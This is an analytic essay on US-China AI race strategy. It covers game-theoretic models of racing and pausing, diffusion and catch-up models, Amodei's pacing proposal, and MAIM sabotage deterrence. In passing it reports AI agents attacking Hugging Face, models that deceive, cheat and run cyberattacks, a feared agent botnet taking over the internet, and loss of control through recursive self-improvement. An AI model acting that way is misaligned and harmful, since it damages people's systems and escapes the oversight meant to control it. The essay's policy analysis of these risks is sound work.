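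If C is below about 2.3, she should race whatever China does, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.3 and 3.75 they are in a trust game, and each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 3.75 she should pause whether or not she trusts China to do the same.

In the middle range, she needs some confidence that China will pause. At C = 3, pausing raises her payoff by 0.1 if China pauses (from 0.4 to 0.5) and lowers it by 0.075 if China races (from −0.375 to −0.45). Pausing is therefore better if the chance that China pauses is at least 0.075 ÷ 0.175, or 43%, so she could be right to pause even if she thinks China is more likely to race. This threshold is very sensitive to C. At 2.5 she would need to be 83% sure that China will pause, and at 3.5 only 13%.

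The thresholds also depend on how bad it is to lose. If second place is worth 0.4 instead of 0, perhaps because the loser shares in the benefits and keeps its independence, a mutual pause is worth 0.7 and the two thresholds fall to 1 and 1.85. So reasons to doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage are also reasons to expect that a pause could hold.

Pausing while a rival races makes sense only because a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% however many states race. If China races, the official faces that 15% whatever she does, but racing too gives her an even chance of the prize if catastrophe is avoided. Racing is therefore better by 0.425, whatever the value of C. A mutual pause can still be stable, but at C = 3 she would have to be 81% sure that China would pause, instead of 43%. If two racers instead create a 40% chance of catastrophe,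 while a lone racer still creates a 15% chance, then for any C between 1.2 and 2.3 she should race if China pauses and pause if China races. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

The example favors pausing because it assumes that a mutual pause removes the risk. If a careful system built after a mutual pause would still carry a 5% risk, the lower threshold rises to 3.75, the same as the upper one. No trust game remains, and the states go straight from a prisoner's dilemma to a situation in which each should pause whatever the other does. An official who hopes to escape the race by building trust is therefore assuming that a pause would lead to much safer systems, and needs a reason to think so.

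### Knowing how far the rival has got

Besides choosing whether to race or pause, states can decide how much safety to give up for speed, and that decision depends on where they think they stand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with competing teams. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from the score. The team with the highest remaining score builds its AI first, and its level of safety is also the probability that the AI works as intended. Success is worth 1 and disaster 0. A rival's success is worth something in between, less as the enmity between the teams grows, and at full enmity it is as bad as a disaster.

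As one would expect, teams take more risks if they hate each other more, or if cutting corners gives them a bigger advantage. But Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. Their formulas cover the case of two fully hostile teams with capability scores between 0 and 2, every score equally likely. The risk is zero if neither team knows any of the scores, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own score, and 42% if both scores are public.

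A team that knows only its own score cuts corners when the score is low, so a reckless team wins only if the other team is weak too. When both scores are public, a pair of strong teams will also cut corners if they are close together, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. (This ranking depends on the enmity. When teams are less hostile and capability matters little, public scores can be safer than private ones.)

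The model fits the official's situation badly in one respect. At full enmity, a rival's success and a disaster count as equally bad, which would make C zero in the worked example. Disaster can be worse than defeat in the model only if the teams are less hostile. But a state could loathe its rival and still think extinction far worse than defeat, and anyone with both fears is in roughly that position.

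The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. In their model of two states, a number they call decisiveness sets how reliably the state that is ahead wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

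More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, which assumes fairly high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities gain little by cutting corners and soon stop. States that can't see each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly, since much of their danger comes from weak states gambling against a rival they can't observe.

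Their best historical example is the American missile programme. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviets had four missiles to their 40. Had they known this earlier, they might have been calmer. Public information had the opposite effect in the case of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its launch showed that the two sides were close, and the United States hurried to launch a satellite of its own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to match its predictions. They are also better evidence about how fast states build things than about how many safety precautions they drop.

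Whether the US and China should show each other their progress thus depends partly on whether small leads in AI decide the race. If an intelligence explosion can turn a lead of a few months into dominance, publishing that progress could make the race worse. If followers can copy the leader cheaply, openness probably helps. But both models describe states that are already competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, since each state can then make its restraint depend on what it sees the other do.

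### Does a bigger catastrophe restrain anyone?

In the worked example, states pause if C is high enough. Published models differ on whether a high C is sufficient, mostly because they assume different sources of risk.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first country to build AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c, which already accounts for how likely a disaster is.

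A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the chance that a cautious country beats a hasty one. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second. If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a trust game, also called a coordination game. A mutual pause is therefore easier to sustain when caution is less of a handicap. For example, suppose A − B is 1. If a cautious country always loses to a hasty one, the shared cost must exceed 0.5 for a mutual pause to be stable. If the cautious country would still win 30% of the time, the cost only has to exceed 0.2.

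Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. They can then agree to be cautious and threaten to accelerate for good if the other side cheats. This works if caution benefits them more than a mutual race in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round, because a country that cheats to grab the lead then risks losing many rounds of future rewards. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, a country that keeps to its strategy can expect nine more rounds of ordinary rewards, but at an even chance it can expect only one. The threat of punishment therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is when the states most need it. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a later model,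 makes compliance depend on how much time a state would have left to respond to a secret breakout.

Whether pausing is rational depends on more than a country's visible lead, because in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) a country can keep the same lead while the time it has to respond shrinks.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether states deploy. To illustrate Tan's structure with invented numbers, suppose that a working AGI is worth 100, that deploying it costs 10, that it has a 50% chance of being safe, and that every country would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A country that deploys first gets 50 − 500 − 10, or −460 on average. A country that lets its rival deploy gets −500, so deploying is better by 40. If every country would lose a million instead, deploying is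 still better by 40, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever country deploys. Tan calls this the "suicide region", the range in which states deploy something they expect to be ruinous.

This is a formal version of the argument that the risk cancels out, and it has the same limit. Tan's country can deploy or let its rival deploy an equally dangerous system, but it can't choose a world in which both wait. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's assumes the rival is accelerating. The result is a good reason not to rely on fear alone once a race is under way, but it doesn't show that a mutual pause would be unstable.

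### Four strategic worlds

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the severity of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Two states each choose to pause or race. A system built by a state that paused is safe, and one built by a state that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result also depends on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage over the loser, and the amount of luck in the race. Four situations, which they call worlds, can follow:

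- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Their formulas give the following ranges of C, in the same units as the worked example. "Little luck" and "more luck" correspond to two of their settings. When one state races and an equally capable state pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time in the first setting and 68% in the second.

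| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, little luck | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| Equal states, more luck | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | None | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, little luck, losing worth 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | None | Above 5.9 |
| One state well ahead, little luck | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

More luck makes pausing attractive at a lower C, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage. One of the two states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' model, so luck doesn't quite represent uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, as they describe it. More luck means that effort leads less reliably to victory, which makes the variable close to the reverse of Emery-Xu's decisiveness.

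The last row shows that a large lead changes the problem the states face. The leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused, and it still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. For a C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even if it expects the laggard to race, but the laggard has so little chance of winning if both pause that it prefers to race. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 15% in a mutual race to about 6%, because the careful state usually wins.

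Laggards may not always gamble on risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technology races, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

### Why the two models differ in emphasis

The RAND researchers stress that incentives will favour acceleration until states find ways to coordinate, while Roussel and colleagues stress that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Despite this difference in emphasis, both models contain a prisoner's dilemma when catastrophe is a small concern and a trust game when it is a larger one. The models differ on what happens when the concern is larger still.

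In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is accelerating gains no safety by holding back. It should accelerate too, however large that cost is, so a mutual race is always stable. In the other model, the danger depends on who wins. When the states are equal and luck plays little part, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, and in those cases the world gets a safe system. Pausing alone therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Because this reduction is small, C must be nearly 9 before pausing alone is worthwhile, but states that fear catastrophe enough can stop racing without trusting each other.

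Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk. A second country probably would add risk, because two hurried projects give the world two chances to lose control, and each pushes the other to hurry more. But if the country already racing is nearly certain to finish first and would be equally reckless without a competitor, the RAND assumption that a second racer adds no risk is close to the truth.

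Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI than before, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above 1.6 or any other figure. Most of the polls are American, and they don't measure what Chinese leaders think. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Both facts are reasons to check how the researchers chose the numbers, though not to doubt the algebra.

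### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single player with settled preferences. The RAND model assumes that governments direct their companies, but executives and investors may get a large share of the winnings, while the harm from a catastrophe falls on everyone. C is therefore lower for them than for the country, and a country whose citizens would prefer to pause may still race. Roussel and colleagues add that an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about the country's long-term interest. To estimate whether China will pause, the official must similarly guess which Chinese leaders and companies will get their way, and for how long.

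Adding competitors to a two-player game usually makes things worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with scores again between 0 and 2, two fully hostile teams that don't know anyone's capability take every precaution. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 60%. It is also harder to trust a whole group to pause. If the official needs four other countries to pause, and thinks each is independently 80% likely to do so, the chance that all four pause is 41%. Even if the payoffs were the same as in the worked example, that would be slightly too low for her to pause at C = 3.

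**A known C.** Nobody can measure how much worse extinction is than defeat, so the official has to guess at both her own C and China's. If she thinks hers is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and she cares only about average payoffs, she should act as if it were 3. Uncertainty about China's C is harder to handle, because if it is below 2.3, China will race even if it is sure that she will pause. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that China's C is that low, she must be 86% sure that China would pause if its C were higher to reach the 43% she needs. Evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control therefore matters as much to her as evidence that they keep their promises.

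**Agreement about the risk.** The models mostly assume that both states make the same estimate of the danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lets competitors disagree about how expensive safety is, but assumes that each knows what the other believes. In practice, each government may think that its own project is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Tan finds that this belief increases the incentive to deploy first. In the example with a disaster worth −1,000, suppose each country thinks that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. The advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 140. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the countries that fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

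Governments may also disagree about how dangerous racing is in general. In the worked example, C = 3 for both countries. If China thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% when one country races and 8% when both do, it would need a C of at least 9 to pause, even if it were certain that the US would. The official still believes the original figures of 15% and 25%, and she would like a mutual pause, but she can see that China will race, so she should race too. Promising China that the US will hold back would not change this, but evidence that persuaded China of the higher figures would put both countries in a trust game.

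## Slowing down from a position of strength

A US official who can neither trust China nor persuade it that racing is dangerous may still have a way to slow down. In the game models, a state that is well ahead sometimes does best to pause even if it expects its rival to race, because it will probably still finish first. The official could therefore try to widen America's lead, then use part of it for safety work while China is still catching up. If the lead is long enough, this plan addresses both the fear of China winning and the fear of losing control of superintelligence, without requiring a promise from Beijing.

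In 2024, Aschenbrenner suggested building an American lead large enough that the country could "cash in" part of it if safety required. Around the time that the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. The idea has since reached mainstream policy writing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead, both to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen America's negotiating position.

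In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which went further by calling for international pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. If China slowed down too, America wouldn't have to give up some of its lead to be cautious.

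### Amodei's plan

Amodei took up the letter's phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

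He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the argument for racing that safety research needs capable systems.

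His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination faces legal obstacles, so governments would have to help.
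3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei also wants to hold China back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he called for the United States to withhold advanced chips, crack down on chip smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. Amodei believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

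He had explained the reasoning in July, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. China makes few advanced chips, so it can't surpass American models without American chips. Distillation lets Chinese companies do better than their chips would otherwise allow. It can bring them within a few months of the best American models, he said, but not past them.

In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and he still wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

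Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". That can be true only if China slows down at least as much as America does. Chip controls might slow China enough, and American restraint might help. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies built less capable models, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from.

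### How long a lead lasts

The economist Li Gan has worked out how much this effect might matter. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at speed *a*, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month, so it is fast when the follower has a lot to learn and slow when it has nearly caught up. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap begins to shrink by *a* + δG₀ a month, and the follower draws level after

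T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / *a*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's speed of learning from the leader divided by the speed of the follower's own research, both measured when the leader stops. The more a follower depends on learning from the leader, the longer the leader can pause.

For example, call the gap 100 points, and suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace. If diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap a month and its own research adds 3.4 points, the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months:

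| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Points a month from diffusion | Points a month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If the leader had kept moving, the follower would have covered those 100 points in six months, because there would always have been more to learn. With the leader standing still, the follower slows down as it gets closer.

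The six-month lead and the 12-month pause are illustrative inputs. Gan takes both from the AI Futures Project and calculates what must be true for them to fit together, which is that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. If a four-month lead bought the same 12 months, the share would have to be 94%, and with an eight-month lead it would be 58%. So the model doesn't show that America could stop for a year. It shows that someone who thinks so, on the strength of a six-month lead, must also think that China gets most of its progress from America. Nobody has measured whether it does. (Gan's main results come from a fuller version, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research. There δ is 10.6% and the initial share is 81%.)

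The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so the size of the lead is realistic. But the follower may be too weak. Its own research produces as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would, whereas 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's compute, which would put China at about 6%. In the closest of Gan's variants, the follower catches up in about nine months. A follower that matched the leader's compute and learned nothing from it would need only 4.4 months.

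Amodei's measures against China would slow both diffusion and the growth of the follower's research capacity. In the fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the longest possible pause from 12 months to 15.2, and halving the growth of research capacity extends it to 13.4. Stopping distillation and theft might therefore allow a longer pause than chip controls would. But the model leaves out each measure's cost and feasibility, and halving one rate may be much harder than halving the other.

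### What the time would buy

Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is another input to the model, from the top of the range Gan considers. If a follower is racing too, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. A 12-month American pause cuts that to 29% if the companies move their research computers to safety work, but only to 71% if they use the computers to serve customers.

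The fall to 29% also depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side. If the follower still finishes its own system, the global chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% with the pause, because a careless Chinese system would follow the careful American one. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the chance after a pause falls to 47%. A government that uses its lead to work on safety therefore has good reason to share the results.

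A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, who proposed a strategy called "contain and verify", objects to the word "race" because a race ends when somebody crosses the finish line. If America built powerful AI first, and safely, China could still build it later. A Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would be a serious threat, however much better the American system was. So America would have to keep China below certain capabilities and be confident that it had stopped trying to reach them. China has the same interest in containing America.

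Getting China to give up might take a dominant lead, which America may never have. The proposal therefore recommends research into ways of confirming that a country isn't developing such AI, treaties to enforce the limits, and stronger defences so that a violation would do less harm. If these methods work, the two countries could also use them to stop before either has won. This is a problem for the official, who sought a lead because she didn't want to rely on an agreement with China. A lead might let her postpone that agreement, but she would eventually need one unless her superintelligence could stop China's by force.

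### Slowing down without stopping

A leader might slow down instead of stopping, as Amodei proposes. In Gan's simple model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken, but a slower one eventually is if both keep going. In the worked example, the leader could slow from 16.7 points a month to 3.4 and stay ahead. But any slowdown shortens the pause it could take later if it needed one. If it halved its pace, the gap would shrink from 100 points towards 37, and the longest pause it could then take without being overtaken would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

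How a rule slows the leader matters as well. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its work becomes too dangerous. Looking at America alone, the ceiling seems to help, because it lowers the chance of an American catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With China racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. Another rule makes researchers use AI models that are some months out of date, which is one way to restrain recursive self-improvement. It cuts America's own risk to 68% and raises the global risk to 87%. (These global figures assume that the first to finish ends the danger.)

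Both rules take effect mostly at the end, when AI is most capable. They hold the leader at a dangerous level while an unrestrained follower catches up. A limit that applies throughout does much better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research instead of half, and 25% to safety, the global risk is 41%. Gan tested particular versions of each rule under one set of invented conditions, so the results don't show that every risk ceiling would fail, or that the speed limit Amodei wants would. They do show that an American regulator can't judge such a rule by its effect on American laboratories alone.

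### How it looks from Beijing

Like China's Foreign Ministry, the state newspaper China Daily rejected Amodei's plan, calling it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that the essay was contradictory. He said Amodei admits that pacing will require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips, computing power and models. The Global Times is Chinese state media, and Sputnik, which republished his remarks, is Russian state media. Both had an interest in finding hostile experts, but his complaint is fair. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

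Even if Amodei sincerely wants a lead only so that American companies have time to be careful, Beijing can't tell that from the policy, because an America that wanted to dominate China would withhold the same chips. Some of the policy's supporters in Washington do want dominance. The history also weakens his case. The United States brought in sweeping export controls in October 2022, nearly four years before he asked for extra time, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as the defensive half of a strategy whose offensive half was to help American companies reach AGI. Anthropic itself wrote, in a 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, that America's task was largely to "avoid squandering our advantage".

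Chinese distrust extends to American AI companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he thinks should be open and cheap for everyone. Americans who race because China will race anyway are making a similar argument.

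Widening the lead also makes the rival more afraid. A three-month lead leaves little time for safety, and one long enough to leave plenty might look like the start of permanent domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Katzke and Futerman argued that China might attack.

A mutual slowdown would not remove the grievance, because freezing both countries' AI where it stood would keep America in front. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. The strength of this objection depends on what China thinks would happen without a deal. A freeze would at least spare it from an American superintelligence if it expects to lose the race, but would deny it victory if it expects to overtake America.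 China has some reason for confidence, since NDTV reports that it has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions.

Amodei could reply that his first two steps restrain American companies and require nothing of China, which would share the harm if one of those companies lost control of its system. He isn't proposing a freeze, so Chinese companies could go on improving their models. He could also say that chip controls make American restraint possible, because no American government would agree to slow down while selling its rival the means to catch up.

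That last reply may be right about American politics, but it doesn't give China a reason to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib would use export controls as a bargaining tool. America would threaten to throttle China's AI industry, but hold off if both countries agreed to pace themselves. Amodei's promise to keep the controls even while coordinating seems to rule out such a trade. He could reply that America can't take chips back once it has sold them, whereas China could leave an agreement whenever it liked. But then China would slow down in exchange for caution that Amodei has already said America should exercise for its own sake.

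The controls could also fail. China can respond by restricting rare earths, which America needs for missiles and drones, and its companies can rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Beijing has also avoided buying some chips that Washington was willing to sell, NDTV reports, in order to develop its own industry. If the controls led China to rely less on America, they could shorten the pause they were meant to make possible, because a follower's own research doesn't fade as it catches up. In one of Gan's variants, the follower learns less from the leader but makes up for it with its own research, so it is still six months behind and moving at the same speed. Diffusion then supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, and the leader can pause for only 7.6 months.

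### Would the leader spend it?

Even a long lead is useless for safety if the country that has it keeps racing. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". On the figures in the worked example, a lead of that size would allow a pause of a year, but Sacks took it as a reason not to lose any time. Trump, too, wants to keep China from catching up, but he attacked Amodei for suggesting that America slow down. For now, then, Washington supports the plan's goal of widening the lead but rejects using it to slow down.

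This may not be peculiar to one administration. A government that wants the largest possible lead will never decide that its lead is large enough, and officials who can't see inside Chinese laboratories will tend to assume that the true lead is shorter than it looks. They also can't easily tell when to pause. In Gan's main calibration, the best time is right at the start, when AI has just learned to automate machine-learning engineering and catastrophe may still seem remote. If the whole process takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time is about 15 months in. An official who didn't know how long the process would take would always have a reasonable argument for waiting.

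The companies have worse incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to an American competitor long before China catches up, so Amodei's second step needs the companies to act together. The companies would also have a reason to use the computers freed by a pause to serve customers, since that is how they make money. In Gan's model, a pause used that way lowers the 80% risk by only nine points.

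Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, but its commitment on evaluators is easier to check, and Amodei reports that they have begun work. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also backed his call to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says that the industry is afraid while governments are not. If commercial greed were the only obstacle to slowing down, one would expect roughly the reverse. However, none of these companies has yet had to give up a lead because an evaluator told it to.

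A government might still use its lead to slow down out of self-interest. "AI safety in parallel" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes an approach in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI because it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. An American president who believed that the next system might escape would have a reason to use a six-month lead this way, regardless of what Beijing thought. A president who didn't believe this would probably try to extend the lead, even if it were already two years.

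## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A president who otherwise wouldn't slow AI development might do so if going faster could provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a strategy on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is named after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. This expectation should deter states from trying.

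The strategy draws on both fears. A rival's project threatens other states whether the rival controls its system or loses control of it, so those states have a reason to stop the project without first working out which disaster is more likely.

Sabotage would come in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project, then interfere with it covertly, for instance by degrading training runs (the long computations that produce a model). If that failed, it could openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. David Abecassis, writing in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the attacker may need the early steps too, because it can't know in advance whether mild measures will be enough. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.)

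Hendrycks and his co-authors think this can work without trust, or even a treaty, because each state relies on its own spies and weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that American assurances that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. Under MAIM, Russia wouldn't need to believe them. To maintain the standoff, states should discuss which projects they would find intolerable, avoid hardening their data centres against attack, and gradually add inspections. The aim is to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

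### What deterrence requires

Such a threat can keep the peace only if five conditions hold:

1. Each side knows what would provoke an attack.
2. Each side can detect the provocation in time to respond.
3. An attack would disable the project.
4. The rival believes that the attack would come.
5. A state that holds back can expect its rivals to leave it alone.

Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions fairly well. A missile launch is an unmistakable provocation, and the victim can usually see the missiles coming and tell who fired them. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, and the attacker knows it. A state that doesn't launch has little reason to fear a first strike, since its enemy would be destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list most of these features in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and find that MAIM either lacks them or has them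 only in doubtful form.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison is unfair. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before the project can do harm. They liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The difference in timing answers one of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that a state might not know who had attacked it, because sabotage halts a project whether or not its owner can identify the saboteur. But acting beforehand makes the first two conditions harder to meet, because the state has to rely on a forecast instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

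### Seeing the threshold in time

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without people, rather than helping human engineers as they do today. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs designing the next generation.

But one may gradually become the other. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis expects AI's usefulness to researchers to grow smoothly. He also points out that training a model to be better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at AI research too, and that developers can improve a model's abilities considerably after training. Foreign spies would struggle to judge how close the speed-up that Amodei already reports is to the red line.

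Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits in talks, and a rival would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far. The point about ambiguity is right in general, but the grid is an easy case because everyone would notice a national blackout. Two governments could look at the same laboratory and disagree in good faith about whether people were still in charge of the research.

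They also disagree with Abecassis about how long a rival would have to act. He worries that a recursion could finish before a rival identified it and responded. They say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would let a rival try several rungs of the escalation ladder, whereas a recursion lasting days or weeks would force it to attack immediately or not at all. Even if the longer estimate is right, the rival still has to notice that the recursion has started. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this problem central to its case against MAIM. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are serving customers or developing more advanced AI.

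Inspections could settle the question, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections, but the threat isn't credible until inspections allow the state to detect violations. To get inspections anyway, the state might have to threaten projects that aren't dangerous, or targets unconnected with AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist the blackmail.

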